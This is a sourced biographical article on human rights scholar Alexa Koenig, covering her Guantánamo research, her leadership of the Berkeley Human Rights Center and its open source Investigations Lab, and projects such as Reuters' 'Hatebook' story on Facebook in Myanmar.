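# Alexa Koenig's career at the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center

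## Education and early career, to 2012

Alexa Koenig is an American lawyer and socio-legal scholar, meaning she studies law with the methods of the social sciences. She is co-faculty director of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, and a research professor at the university's law school. Agor's *Events by Alexa Koenig*, a 2026 biography, also lists a lectureship in investigative reporting at the journalism school. Much of her later work concerns online evidence of war crimes. She co-founded the Center's Investigations Lab and directed the development of the Berkeley Protocol, a guide to online investigations that the Center issued with the UN Human Rights Office. Before 2012, her research relied instead on long interviews with people, many of whom were men the United States had once held at Guantánamo Bay.

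### The Center and open source investigation

The Human Rights Center investigates war crimes and other serious abuses, and trains students and advocates to do the same. It was founded in 1994. The money came from the Sandler Family Supporting Foundation, according to the Center's own account, quoted in SourceWatch's *Human Rights Center of the University of California*. Herbert and Marion Sandler, the couple behind the foundation, ran the mortgage lender Golden West Financial together for about four decades and were honorary co-chairs of the Center's advisory board in the mid-2000s.

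Eric Stover directed the Center during those years. He had previously run Physicians for Human Rights, which uses medicine and forensic science to investigate abuses, and the human rights programme of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to The Daily Aztec. The Center shared this scientific bent, and its partners in the mid-2000s included a Salvadoran group that searches for disappeared children and the California Department of Justice's DNA laboratory. By then its researchers had worked in more than a dozen countries, including Iraq, Rwanda, Uganda and the former Yugoslavia. The Los Angeles Times reported in *UC Berkeley program on human rights, war crimes wins $1-million grant* (2015) that the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia had used the Center's work, as had the International Criminal Court (ICC), the permanent court in The Hague for genocide,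 war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression.

The Center later became known for open source investigation, which means finding facts from information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as social media posts and satellite images. The term is unrelated to open source software. An investigator might find a video of a burning village on a public account, then work out where it was filmed by matching the ridge line and road to satellite images. Confidential witness statements and intercepted phone calls are not open source material. Koenig came to this work late, after film school, casino politics and a law degree she earned at night.

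### From tribal public relations to law

Koenig took her BA at the University of California, Los Angeles, where she had won a place in the School of Theater, Film and Television. She paid for it with financial aid and merit scholarships. After college she worked for a children's environmental education programme, then heard from a colleague about a public relations job with about 60 tribal governments in California, which she took.

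This comes from an interview with Lindsay Freeman in *Alexa Koenig*, a 2020 profile for ATLAS, a network of women in international law. The interview is the main source for Koenig's motives, but it is friendly, since Freeman was also Koenig's colleague at the Center.

Soon after Koenig started, police began raiding reservations and closing bingo parlours. The tribes took the dispute to the voters, and Koenig, one of the few public relations consultants in the field, became a media coordinator for two ballot measures. Proposition 5, which passed in 1998, required the state to allow certain kinds of gambling on tribal land. California's supreme court struck most of it down the following year. Proposition 1A amended the state constitution in March 2000 to overcome the ruling. Koenig describes these years as formative and says they alerted her to little-noticed human rights crises inside the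 United States.

A remark at work prompted Koenig to go to law school. Someone who usually ignored her said that she was small, blonde, female and young, and that if she wanted the California legislature to listen, she should get "every big fat degree you can get". She enrolled at the University of San Francisco and took classes at night so that she could keep working on tribal issues during the day.

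There she took every human rights and international course on offer and also earned a certificate in intellectual property and cyberlaw. By her own account, the combination was luck. She told Freeman that the two subjects had seemed unrelated at the time, and that about a decade passed before she used them together in her work.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 came in her second year. Koenig says the government's treatment of Muslims afterward horrified her and looked much like what she had seen of its treatment of Native Americans. She focused on human rights in the "war on terror" from then on.

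After graduating, she taught legal research, writing and analysis at the same law school, on a contract without benefits. She loved teaching but grew frustrated with the limits of the post and with how little law seemed able to change society. She entered Berkeley's doctoral programme in Jurisprudence and Social Policy to study law's apparent limits. The programme is part of the university's law school but teaches law through history, philosophy and the social sciences.

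Independent biographies agree on the degrees. RightsCon's *Alexa Koenig* lists the BA summa cum laude, the JD (the American professional law degree) magna cum laude with the cyberlaw certificate, and the PhD in Jurisprudence and Social Policy. Physicians for Human Rights' *Advisory Council* adds an MA in the same field. Neither biography dates the degrees, but other facts narrow the range. If September 2001 fell in her second year of law school, she began in about 2000, just after the Proposition 1A campaign. A November 2008 report lists her as a PhD student.

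### The Guantánamo study

That report, *Guantánamo and Its Aftermath*, was about the men whom the United States had held without trial at its naval base in Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, and then released. Most had first been held in US prisons in Afghanistan. The lead authors were Stover and Laurel Fletcher, then director of the law school's International Human Rights Law Clinic, and Koenig was one of six other authors.

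*Guantánamo and Its Aftermath* (Fletcher, Stover and colleagues, 2008) drew on interviews with 112 people between July 2007 and July 2008. Sixty-two were former detainees living in nine countries, who had spent just over three years in custody on average. The other 50 included government officials, detainees' lawyers and former camp staff. The researchers kept no record of the interviewees' identities, a common precaution when exposure could harm people.

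They then compared the testimony with the public record. Twelve Berkeley students coded 1,215 news reports, published between 2002 and 2006, into a database, typically filling more than 200 fields for each article. Arabic names are spelled in many ways in English, so the team used an algorithm that groups names by sound to match the men in the articles to a list of released detainees. The coders reached an agreement score of 70 per cent, which the team judged good enough for such vague and complicated material. Because the articles were publicly available, this part of the project was already, in a modest way, an open source investigation, years before the Center had a programme for it.

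Fletcher and colleagues found that the United States had paid cash bounties for suspects in Afghanistan and elsewhere, and had dropped the battlefield hearings that the Geneva Conventions require to separate fighters from civilians. They concluded that the bounties had led to the capture of many people with no link to Al Qaeda or the Taliban. In the summer of 2002, a senior CIA analyst had already judged that about a third of the 600 men then at Guantánamo had no connection to terrorism, and the camp's commander later estimated that half the detainees were held by mistake.

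Men who had been held at the American prison at Bagram, in Afghanistan, described being beaten, hung by the arms for long periods, deprived of sleep and terrorized with dogs. At Guantánamo, commanders ran the whole camp to suit the interrogators, even replacing detainees' names with numbers. Of the 55 men who discussed their interrogations there, 31 called them abusive and 24 reported no problems. The complaints included short shackling, extreme temperatures and prolonged isolation, often all at once. When guards dropped or threw the Quran, detainees responded with hunger strikes and other protests. The guards then used force and solitary confinement, and more protests followed.

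After their release, two-thirds of the men reported lasting psychological or emotional trauma, and only six of the 62 had regular jobs. Neighbours and employers still suspected them because no court had cleared them. Patricia Wald, a former American appeals judge who had also sat on the Yugoslavia tribunal, wrote in the foreword that the abuse resembled what Bosnian Muslims had suffered in Serbian camps. Fletcher and colleagues called for an independent commission with subpoena power and full access to classified files.

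The study's 62 interviews are strong evidence that these practices occurred, though they are weak evidence of how common the practices were. The researchers said they could not generalise to the more than 500 men released by then, but they thought it reasonable to treat the experiences as representative of a much larger number, because government and independent inquiries had found the same patterns. The sample leaned towards Afghans and Western Europeans. It may also over-represent men in touch with campaigners, because campaign groups helped the researchers in the field and the study's partner, the Center for Constitutional Rights, had led the court battle against the detentions. However, 24 men had no complaint about their interrogations, which would be surprising if the men had been chosen for their grievances.

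In 2009, the University of California Press published a book on the same subject, *The Guantánamo Effect*, to which Koenig contributed alongside Stover, Fletcher and Stephen Smith Cody. She was also programme manager of the Witness to Guantánamo Project, which filmed interviews with former detainees.

### The dissertation

Koenig's doctoral research used the same men's experiences to examine a legal question. International law forbids both torture and a wider range of abuse that falls short of it, called "cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment". The treaties do not define this second category, so judges have had to define it case by case. Such definitions mattered a great deal in those years. Under a Justice Department memorandum of August 2002, physical pain counted as torture only if it was on the level of organ failure or death. The Bush administration withdrew the memorandum in December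 2004.

In *Indefinite Detention / Enduring Freedom*, Koenig analysed 78 interviews with former Guantánamo detainees, concentrating on their answers to one question about their worst experience in detention. She compared these answers with what courts recognise as ill-treatment. She argues that judges have increasingly distorted the prohibition's intended breadth, and that existing case law does not cover many of the harms the men described.

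Koenig attributes the mismatch to identity, because the treatment the men found worst tended to threaten their sense of who they were. She argues this in most detail about sexual violence against male prisoners, where the injury depends heavily on what an act means in the victim's culture. A court that considers only how much pain an act caused will underrate that injury. She therefore wants judges to consider culture when assessing both how severe the treatment was (the objective half of their analysis) and how the victim experienced it (the subjective half).

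Koenig then turns to what she calls social death, in which a man survives detention physically but loses the ties and standing that made him somebody to other people. For many of the former detainees, this continued after their release. The joblessness and suspicion described in the 2008 study look like a continuation of the original harm. Koenig likewise concludes that much of the prisoners' resistance was fundamentally a struggle to keep their identity, and she warns that prison authorities who miss this endanger their own staff as well as the prisoners.

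Asking people for the worst thing that happened to them selects for extremes, and it cannot show how common any practice was. It can help show which harms the law overlooks, which was Koenig's aim, because a well-attested case counts for that purpose even if it is rare. A harder objection is that guards and interrogators need to know in advance what the law forbids, and a standard that varies with each prisoner's culture gives them less warning. This objection has some force for obscure taboos but very little for acts such as throwing a Quran on the floor of a camp full of Muslims.

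Koenig opens the dissertation with the broader claim that Guantánamo extended the American habit of using prison for social control beyond the country's borders. She discusses a possible link with the growth of "supermax" prisons, which keep inmates in near-total isolation. She returned to the comparison in *Extreme Punishment* (2015), a collection of studies of detention, incarceration and solitary confinement that she edited with Keramet Reiter, a scholar of American prisons.

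### Hiding in Plain Sight

While still a doctoral student, Koenig joined another of Stover's projects, this time about suspects who had escaped custody. She, Stover and the political scientist Victor Peskin interviewed people who had spent their careers trying to get war crimes suspects arrested, an effort that dates back some 70 years to the aftermath of the Second World War. The project took six years and led to *Hiding in Plain Sight*, which the University of California Press published in 2016. Koenig, who was fairly new to the field, told Freeman that the interviews were an extraordinary education and one of the high points of her career.

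The problem behind the book is that international courts have no police. The ICC can issue a warrant, but it relies on others to carry it out, usually governments with their own reasons for acting or not. Interview Her's *Alexa Koenig* lists articles on two such cases that Koenig co-wrote in the year the book appeared.

One concerned Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs. The Yugoslavia tribunal indicted him in 1995, but he stayed free for 13 years, toward the end living in Belgrade with a false name and a large beard. Serbian authorities arrested him in July 2008, within weeks of a pro-European government taking office. The other concerned Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, who never hid. He kept making state visits after ICC judges issued a first warrant for him in 2009, and in 2015 South Africa let him fly home, although as a member of the court it was obliged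 to arrest him. Detective work alone does not explain the difference, because Bashir's whereabouts were known and no government that could have arrested him chose to.

Stover had first taken Koenig on as a research assistant. In May 2012 he hired her as the Center's executive director.

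## Leading the Human Rights Center and the 2015 MacArthur Award

Koenig had joined the Center as a graduate researcher in 2007, she recalled in *Covering Gender-Based Violence* (2025), a talk recorded for Bellingcat, a group that investigates wars and crimes using online material. Stover led the Center in those years with Camille Crittenden, whom Koenig succeeded as executive director. In *Interview with Alexa Koenig*, she told Parker that Stover and Crittenden had seen early on how smartphones, social media and satellite images would change human rights research. In 2009 the Center held a workshop called Soul of the New Machine, which Koenig thinks was the first global meeting on the subject.

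Koenig was executive director for about ten years. *Human rights by other means* (Krieger, 2024) reports that Betsy Popken, a lawyer who had divided her time between corporate practice and peace negotiations, took the title in 2022. The change must have come late in the year, because NSI's *Alexa Koenig and Lindsay Freeman Biographies* (2022) still listed Koenig as executive director in August. In early 2023 Parker introduced Koenig as both co-executive director and co-faculty director, so she and Popken probably shared the executive post for a while. By February 2025 Koenig was using only the faculty title.

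### Two kinds of director

An executive director runs the organisation. Krieger describes Popken as responsible for all of the Center's administration. A faculty director is usually a senior academic who guides a university centre's research and teaching. In the Los Angeles Times's 2015 coverage of the Center, Koenig explained the budget, while Stover, then faculty director, talked about bringing Silicon Valley companies together with international prosecutors.

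Both jobs have left time for research. As executive director, Koenig studied victims who formally took part in the Cambodia tribunal's proceedings as civil parties. Popken leads the Center's work on peace negotiations and a project on how generative AI affects human rights. Koenig had mixed feelings about management. In 2020 she warned readers of Freeman's profile against becoming managers too soon, because they could find themselves "stuck with administration" and advancing other people's careers, and advised them to build up a body of work first.

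Koenig also said that academics and practitioners each dismissed her as belonging to the other profession, and that event organisers invited men both senior and junior to her to speak on her speciality instead of her. She named no one, and this is only her account, but it suggests why a faculty title might have been worth having even after she had published several books.

The "co-" in that title means that Koenig shares the post, most likely with Stover, who held it in 2015, although her published biographies don't name the other holder. Popken was still executive director when Krieger profiled her in January 2024, and Tech Policy Press' undated contributor page, *Betsy Popken*, gives her the same title.

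### Money and staff

Under Koenig in 2015, the Center usually employed eight to ten people on a budget of about $1.8 million a year. She told the Los Angeles Times that almost all of the money had to come from foundations and individual donors.

Five years later, she told Freeman that she had no job security. Everyone at the Center worked on a one-year contract, and the Center had to raise the money for their salaries from outside the university. Berkeley's law school had recently taken its other staff off such contracts, leaving only the employees of its research centres on them. Koenig said the insecurity added a great deal of stress, though she thought most people in non-profit work faced it too. One-year contracts also suited the work badly, because a war crimes case can take ten years to get from the first inquiries to a judgment.

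The Center has grown since then. Krieger counted about 15 full-time faculty and professional staff and some 15 consultants in January 2024. At least some posts still had short contracts. In January 2026 the Center advertised for an associate director to help run and raise money for its student Investigations Lab. UC Berkeley's *Associate Director of Student Programming* (2026) offered a renewable one-year term at a salary between $64,228 and $122,272.

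### The MacArthur Award

In February 2015 the Center won the $1 million MacArthur Award for Creative and Effective Institutions from the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation, a large private funder in Chicago. The award is meant to reward outstanding non-profit organisations and make them more stable. The Foundation based each sum on the size of the winner's budget, and that year's awards ranged from $350,000 to $1 million. Winners typically spend the money on things that project grants rarely cover, such as cash reserves, strategic planning and new computer systems.

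The foundation accepts no nominations. It chooses among organisations that it has already funded, whose work is central to one of its main programmes and which have reached a critical point in their development. They must also show strong leadership and sound finances. The award is therefore good evidence that an experienced funder who knew the Center's work thought well of it, but the Center competed only with other organisations the foundation had funded.

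Nine organisations won in 2015, and most worked on American domestic questions. Three others received the full $1 million: Forest Trends, which promotes the economic value of forests; the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how people understand social issues; and the National Institute on Money in State Politics, which tracks campaign finance. iCivics, a civics education project founded by former Supreme Court justice Sandra Day O'Connor, and the Roosevelt Campus Network, which involves students in public policy, received $750,000 each. Firelight Media, which supports documentary filmmakers, and the John Howard Association of Illinois, a prison watchdog, received $500,000 each. The smallest award, $350,000, went to Asistencia Legal por los Derechos Humanos, a legal aid group in Mexico City.

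Elspeth Revere, the foundation's vice president in charge of the awards, told the Los Angeles Times that the Center combined "rigorous, leading-edge scientific research with on-the-ground work". She said this had improved understanding of abuses and helped hold perpetrators to account.

Koenig planned to use the money to start an endowment and to pay for research on sexual violence. ABA Journal's *MacArthur grant nonprofit winners include law school center, retired justice's civics program* described the research as an expansion of an existing programme. Koenig said the endowment would give the Center "a sense of stability". American universities usually spend 4 or 5 per cent of an endowment each year, so even if the whole $1 million had gone into the fund, it would have provided at most about $50,000 a year. That was less than 3 per cent of the Center's budget and would not have covered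 one salary at the bottom of the range in the 2026 advertisement. The staff were still on one-year contracts in 2020, as one would expect with a fund of that size.

The Center won the award, according to the MacArthur Foundation's page *Human Rights Center, University of California, 2015 MacArthur Award Recipient* (2015), though some profiles, including one by WhoWhatWhy, name Koenig as the winner. The mistake is easy to make because the foundation is much better known for its fellowships, the so-called genius grants, which at the time gave individuals $625,000 over five years to spend as they liked. Koenig had been executive director for less than three years when the Center received the award, and much of the work it recognized predated her time in that role. However, the criteria included leadership and financial management, which were largely her responsibility.

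### Advising the ICC prosecutor

Koenig's work with the ICC grew out of the many cases its prosecutor's office was losing around 2010 to 2012, as the court approached its tenth anniversary. Researchers at the Center looked into why. Koenig told Bellingcat that the judges' main complaint was a lack of evidence to back up what witnesses said.

Photographs, videos and social media posts could supply some of that support, and Alison Cole was among the first to see this. She had been an ICC investigator before moving to the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group. Writing for International Justice Monitor in 2015, Cole traced her interest to the court's investigation in Libya, where people had uploaded huge amounts of material about the fighting to YouTube, Twitter and Facebook. Some of it was very hard to check. One video was said to show mass rape, but it had disappeared from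 YouTube, and the head of a UN inquiry questioned the allegations. Cole wanted to settle how the court would handle such evidence before large amounts of it arrived.

In October 2013 the Center held a workshop in Salzburg with the prosecutor's office and others. CITRIS, a technology research institute at the University of California, was a partner in the event, and its *Digital Fingerprints* describes the workshop as a meeting on using digital evidence to prosecute atrocities. The workshop report urged governments to pay for more digital investigators at the court and recommended that ICC staff attend RightsCon, a conference on technology and human rights, in San Francisco the following March. Staff attended and, according to HuffPost, compared the court to someone with an old flip phone in a world of smartphones. The court had hired a cyber investigator only the year before.

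Koenig and Cole then helped set up the Technology Advisory Board for the prosecutor's office, and Koenig became co-chair. The Center had earlier helped create a separate Scientific Advisory Board. That board meets once a year and advises the prosecutor on scientific evidence (International Criminal Court, 2018).

The technology board advised the prosecutor, who was free to ignore it. In June 2020, two of its members, Jay Aronson and Enrique Piracés of Carnegie Mellon University, published their own recommendations on ICC Forum in *The OTP and ICC Can Take Advantage of Open Source Evidence* (OTP stands for the Office of the Prosecutor). They urged investigators to save online material quickly, because platforms often delete it. But saving everything creates problems later, because lawyers must review what they hold and disclose relevant findings to the defence. Aronson and Piracés suggested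 that software could sort and label the files while people judged whether they were authentic, reflecting what AI could do in 2020. They also wanted defence lawyers to have access to the same tools.

They mostly criticized the institution. They wrote that good tools already existed but the court was not using them effectively, and that buying more would achieve little unless staff had time to learn and fewer procedures to get through. Both men had been advising the court for more than five years by then, and their criticism suggests that it fixed its problems much more slowly than outside experts could identify them.

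Koenig was still co-chair when Freeman interviewed her in 2020. NSI left the position out of its August 2022 list, but that list was openly incomplete. By early 2023 Parker was describing the position as a former post, so Koenig's term ended between 2020 and early 2023.

### Digital evidence of sexual violence

The Center had started a programme on sexual violence in conflict, led by Kim Thuy Seelinger, at about the same time as its work with the ICC. The two efforts were largely separate for years. When Koenig trained in war crimes investigation, the course covered sexual violence in its own unit, separate from online research. She has spent much of her recent career trying to connect the two subjects.

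One reason is that courts rarely punish these crimes. In her 2025 talk, Koenig cited the ICC's case against Al Hassan over crimes in Timbuktu, Mali. The judges convicted him on most charges but not those of sexual and gender-based violence, despite what Koenig considered abundant evidence.

She and her colleagues, including the lawyer Ulic Egan, asked three groups what stood in the way of using digital evidence: investigators who handle sexual violence by traditional means such as interviews and medical records, open source investigators, and experts on gender. The open source investigators often did not know how people talk online about such stigmatized crimes, which differs from how they talk about the bombing of a hospital. The traditional investigators ranged from sceptical to hostile. They had spent 20 or 30 years developing methods that put survivors first and persuading judges to accept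 a survivor's testimony without corroboration. They feared that if prosecutors started bringing videos to court, judges would come to expect one every time.

This worry is serious, and the Center's own history supports it. Its researchers had found that ICC judges wanted more corroboration, and much of Koenig's work since then has focused on how to provide it. Survivors' advocates have been fighting that same demand in cases of sexual violence.

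Koenig answers that digital material can be used alongside testimony. It occasionally shows the crime itself, but more often it helps indirectly, for example by showing that a particular military unit was in a town when the attacks took place. Investigators can also look for "proxy indicators", events that tend to accompany sexual violence, such as soldiers burning villages or separating women and girls from men and boys. She thinks AI could help find places where several of these signs coincide. Soldiers burn villages for many reasons, so a single sign proves little, and even several together are more useful for deciding where to investigate than for convicting anyone.

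Using this evidence to establish context seems to answer the sceptics best. To convict someone of rape as a war crime, prosecutors must link it to an armed conflict. For a crime against humanity, they must show that it was part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and for genocide they must prove an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. A survivor can rarely testify to any of this from her own experience. Satellite images, troop movements and commanders' public statements can help to establish it, while her account of the rape still stands by itself. But judges who have seen direct footage of a rape in one case may well expect it in the next, and Koenig's argument does not remove that risk.

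Careless investigators can also do harm well before a trial. Koenig had heard of people asking the public online to help identify the men who committed a rape, and of the backlash this brought against both the survivor and the investigators. In other cases, online posts had revealed that someone was a victim of sexual violence, and survivors who had agreed to testify withdrew their accounts. In some communities, a woman risks expulsion from her family or death if people learn that she has been raped.

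Koenig recommends specialised training for anyone who does this work. She wants open source investigators to learn about stigma and the language of these crimes, and traditional investigators to learn how much digital material can do besides show the act itself. Both groups, in her view, should handle this material to forensic and ethical standards and treat it as a complement to testimony. She also pointed her audience to an international protocol on investigating sexual violence, which first appeared around 2014 and was written for traditional investigations. The Center now teaches the careful use of online methods in its courses for professionals.

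Agor lists the book *At an Intersection: Using Open Source Information to Investigate Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*, which the University of California Press plans to publish in 2027.

### Current posts and honours

In 2026 Koenig is co-faculty director, a research professor and a lecturer in journalism, and she also directs the Investigations Lab. Agor shortens the first title to "faculty director", but UC Berkeley's notice from January includes the "co-", and the university is the better authority on its own posts. Parker called her an adjunct professor in early 2023, as does the undated biography from Physicians for Human Rights, but Bellingcat introduced her as a research professor in February 2025, so her title most likely changed between those two dates.

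Outside Berkeley, she sits on the advisory council of Physicians for Human Rights. She co-chaired the Human Rights Law Committee of the International Bar Association, a worldwide lawyers' body, and later became an adviser to it. The same biography lists her on the American Association for the Advancement of Science's committee on scientific freedom.

Koenig's personal honours include the Global Human Rights Award from the San Francisco chapter of the United Nations Association and a teaching prize from the Northern California branch of Phi Beta Kappa, the academic honour society. Berkeley gave her its Mark Bingham Award for Excellence. A women's group at Harvard Law School named her a Woman Inspiring Change in 2020, and she has appeared on a list of "100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics".

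## Teaching and the Investigations Lab

At the law school, Koenig teaches human rights and international criminal law, with a focus on how new technology is changing both fields. She also designed a course on investigating war crimes and human rights abuses, which she taught with a colleague. At the journalism school, she teaches investigative reporting. Associated Press media writer Bauder reports in *Detailed 'open source' news investigations are catching on* that in autumn 2021 Berkeley became the first college to offer an investigative reporting class devoted to open source techniques. He does not name the teacher, but the class fits Koenig's lectureship.

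Koenig told Bauder that reporters should choose tools to suit the story, not the other way round. By then, news organisations that wanted to set up investigative units were regularly contacting her for advice or for students. The Investigations Lab had been training students for this kind of work for about five years.

### Founding the Lab

Koenig and Andrea Lampros, then the Center's associate director, opened the Lab in September 2016. Human rights groups were receiving videos from survivors and could not tell whether they were genuine. Koenig told PBS News Hour in February 2017 that a university could supply the labour these groups couldn't afford, and that the students would leave with skills employers increasingly wanted. She also hoped to find out how online material could support legal cases, a question lawyers still had few clear answers to.

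Koenig told Freeman that almost nobody took the Lab seriously at first. The exceptions were its first two partners, Amnesty International and the Center for Justice and Accountability, which represents survivors of torture and other serious abuses in court. The Amnesty partnership was Sam Dubberley's idea. Dubberley, a former journalist who had covered conflicts for about a decade, ran Amnesty's Digital Verification Corps, a network of student volunteers who find and check online material for the organisation's researchers. He travelled from Europe a few times a year to help train the Berkeley students.

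Berkeley was the Corps's founding university, according to UC Santa Cruz. Lampros later trained Santa Cruz students as well. By February 2017 Dubberley was running similar groups in South Africa, Britain and Canada. Three years later the Corps had more than 100 volunteers at six universities: Berkeley, Cambridge, Essex, Hong Kong, Pretoria and Toronto.

The Center calls the Lab the first university-based human rights investigations lab "of its kind", in a description reproduced in Hitotsubashi University's *Human Rights Center, UC Berkeley*. The claim holds if "its kind" means a programme that trains large numbers of students, including undergraduates, to do open source investigations for outside partners. The claim is weaker if the phrase covers any university group doing such investigations. Forensic Architecture, which reconstructs attacks from videos, satellite images and building plans,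 has worked from Goldsmiths, University of London, since 2010, although it is mainly a professional research agency. Berkeley also started only months before the other universities in the Corps.

### How a project works

A project usually begins when an advocacy group, a newsroom or a legal team asks for help. The Syrian Archive, which preserves videos of abuses in the Syrian war, turned to Berkeley because it had more than 30,000 videos left to check after verifying about 3,800. Koenig told the Columbia Journalism Review in *Q&A* (2023) that some projects last a semester or two and others several years.

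Koenig and Lampros choose students from many disciplines, looking for useful languages and regional knowledge. One of the first was Youstina Youssef, a political science student who grew up in Cairo and could use her native Arabic to work on videos from Syria. New students learn to run reverse image searches, which show where else a picture has appeared online. They also practise reading satellite images, monitoring live streams, recording their findings and protecting themselves online. Then they join teams led by other students.

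Each team searches for relevant posts and checks their technical data, content and source. This can be very slow. Haley Willis, then in her second year, was trying to locate a video from Aleppo and noticed a white dome behind a building. Syria had no Google Street View and addresses were hard to look up, so she searched pre-war satellite images of the neighbourhood for white circles and narrowed them down to about two. Willis told PBS that investigators should never claim to be completely sure unless they are. Another student, Ariela Levy, said that a single video could take four hours or a week to check and then turn out to be fake.

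When the students have done all they can, they hand their research to the partner for final analysis. In the Lab's first five months, more than 60 volunteers spent over 1,500 hours on verification. They identified a type of cluster munition used in and around Aleppo, and the Syrian Archive included the finding in a verified dataset it sent to the United Nations.

Ben Taub, who covered Syria for The New Yorker, told PBS that such material was extremely useful for advocacy but often could not connect a senior official to a crime. A video of a hospital blowing up does not show that President Bashar al-Assad ordered the attack. To prove that he did, prosecutors would need something like a signed order.

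The work can go much faster in easier conditions. After a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020, ten Berkeley students and alumni joined students at Cambridge and Amnesty's researchers to map police violence against protesters across the United States. Kell (2020) reported for the university that they went through 500 videos in ten days. American streets are far easier to identify than those of wartime Aleppo because they have Google Street View coverage and shop signs in English.

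### "Hatebook"

The Lab's best-known project was about Facebook in Myanmar. By early 2018 some 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, had fled a military crackdown, and a UN investigator had said that people were using Facebook to incite violence against them. In April Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, told American senators that the company was hiring dozens more Burmese speakers to review hate speech. Steve Stecklow of Reuters worked with the Lab's students on a story about the hate speech Facebook was still leaving online.

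Reuters published the story, known as "Hatebook", that August. It drew on more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos attacking the Rohingya or other Muslims in Myanmar, almost all of them in Burmese. Users called Muslims dogs, maggots and rapists, and urged people to shoot or exterminate them. Some of the material had been on Facebook for as long as six years. The company's rules already banned such attacks, and when Reuters showed it some of the posts, it removed them and said that all had violated its policies.

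According to Kell's 2019 profile, *Doctor, lawyer, open source investigator?*, the Lab collected and translated the posts. But the text of Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) credits the collection jointly to Reuters and the Center. The joint credit is the safer account, since Reuters published the work and had no reason to overstate the students' part.

Reuters journalists did the reporting on why Facebook had failed. They interviewed more than half a dozen former content monitors and obtained messages from a private group in which activists had raised problems with Facebook staff. They found that the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015, a year in which it had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar. Facebook outsourced most of the monitoring to Accenture. People had been warning the company about the danger since 2013. The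 reporters also tried the site's translation tool on a post calling for the killing of Muslims, and it produced "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar".

The collection was strong evidence that Facebook was leaving up material that broke its own rules. It could not show how common the material was, because the researchers had gone looking for it and Facebook did not publish its data on hate speech in Myanmar.

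In 2019 Reuters won the Pulitzer Prize for international reporting for its series "Myanmar Burning". The students had helped with one story in this much larger investigation, so Koenig gave the Lab too much credit when she told Freeman that the story they worked on "went on to win the Pulitzer Prize". The Pulitzer Prizes' *Staff of Reuters* (2019) names only the news agency's staff, with special mention of Wa Lone and Kyaw Soe Oo. The judges honoured them for exposing the military units and Buddhist villagers responsible for expelling and murdering Rohingya. Authorities had arrested the two men in December 2017 while they were investigating the massacre of ten Rohingya men.

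### Students, jobs and recent investigations

The Lab's size is hard to track because people have counted it in different ways.

| Date | Students | Languages | Fields of study | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | More than 60 | More than 20 | Several majors and the law school | PBS News Hour |
| Spring 2019 | Up to 100 a year | More than 30 since 2016 | More than 20 majors | Kell |
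| 2020 | 67 | 28 | 33 majors and minors | Freeman |
| January 2026 | Hundreds since 2016 | More than 70 since 2016 | More than two dozen majors and minors since 2016 | UC Berkeley |

The apparent increase from 28 languages to more than 70 is partly because the first figure covers one group of students and the second covers everyone who had ever worked in the Lab. Figures for the number of students trained each year also varied. Félim McMahon, the Lab's director in the late 2010s, told Codrea-Rado that it was producing 80 trained students a year, but her article elsewhere put the number at more than 100.

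McMahon had helped establish Storyful, a news agency that specialised in social media. In 2019 he said he would happily send dozens of the students to newsrooms, UN fact-finding teams or disaster zones. Employers had hired ten of the students that academic year. Willis joined The New York Times on a one-year fellowship and was still working there in 2022. Charlotte Godart, an economics graduate, went to Bellingcat to run training sessions, and Levy went to Amnesty. Mazelle Etessami, a 2018 graduate, was setting up a similar programme at Hong Kong University.

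These are good results for a three-year-old programme, although Kell was writing for the university and naturally chose its successes. Ten jobs in a year also means most students did not go straight into the field. About 70 to 80 per cent of the Lab's students had been women, which neither founder had expected. Lampros thought the Lab had given people who would not ordinarily be drawn to satellite analysis another way into technology. Koenig considered it part of her job to press organisations to hire them.

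By 2026 the Lab was taking on up to a dozen investigations each academic year. One of the most prominent recent ones concerned CECOT, a huge prison in El Salvador to which the United States sent 252 Venezuelans in March and April 2025. Human Rights Watch (2025) and Cristosal, a Central American rights group, concluded that guards and riot police there had systematically abused the Venezuelans, in many cases to the point of torture. The two groups interviewed 40 of the former detainees and 150 relatives, lawyers and acquaintances, and used the Lab's research to help corroborate the detainees' accounts.

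The students used satellite images and visitors' social media videos to help reconstruct the prison's layout, according to Briefly's *What 60 Minutes' didn't air*. If a former prisoner's description of the building matches the layout, the rest of his account is easier to believe, although the layout cannot show that a guard beat someone. Koenig and her colleagues had similarly compared Guantánamo detainees' testimony with public material in 2008, but mostly had news reports to work from.

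The Center also contributed open source research on harm at protests to "Charting the Crackdown", a report by Physicians for Human Rights. In one video about the project, a student researcher analyzes a single incident to show how an investigator would examine it.

### Watching violent footage

Students in the Lab may spend hours looking at people being killed or injured. This can cause secondary trauma, a loose term for the anxiety, depression and other stress reactions that can come from exposure to someone else's suffering. It sometimes leads to post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

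Two studies from 2015 suggest that the risk is substantial. In an online survey of human rights workers, 19.4 per cent of respondents met the criteria for PTSD, though the survey was not limited to people who watched footage. The other study, *Making Secondary Trauma a Primary Issue* by Dubberley, Griffin and Bal, focused on people who viewed traumatic eyewitness material at work. Of those in human rights and humanitarian jobs, 44 per cent reported high or very high personal effects, such as nightmares, flashbacks and feelings of isolation.

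From the start, the Lab's training covered how to protect students from distressing material, with Lampros as "resiliency manager". Students learned to watch a video without sound first, and never to watch alone or at home. Koenig also recommends shrinking the picture when nobody needs to analyse it, turning off autoplay and labelling graphic files so that colleagues know what to expect. Team members can divide up material according to what upsets each of them most. She advises people to know their normal sleeping and drinking habits so that they notice changes.

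The pandemic made the rule about working at home impossible to keep. Koenig and Lampros begin their 2023 TIME piece, *Find Meaning on Social Media*, with a session in March 2021, when students and staff, each at home, searched for footage of the violence in Myanmar. They kept one another company on Zoom, mostly without speaking.

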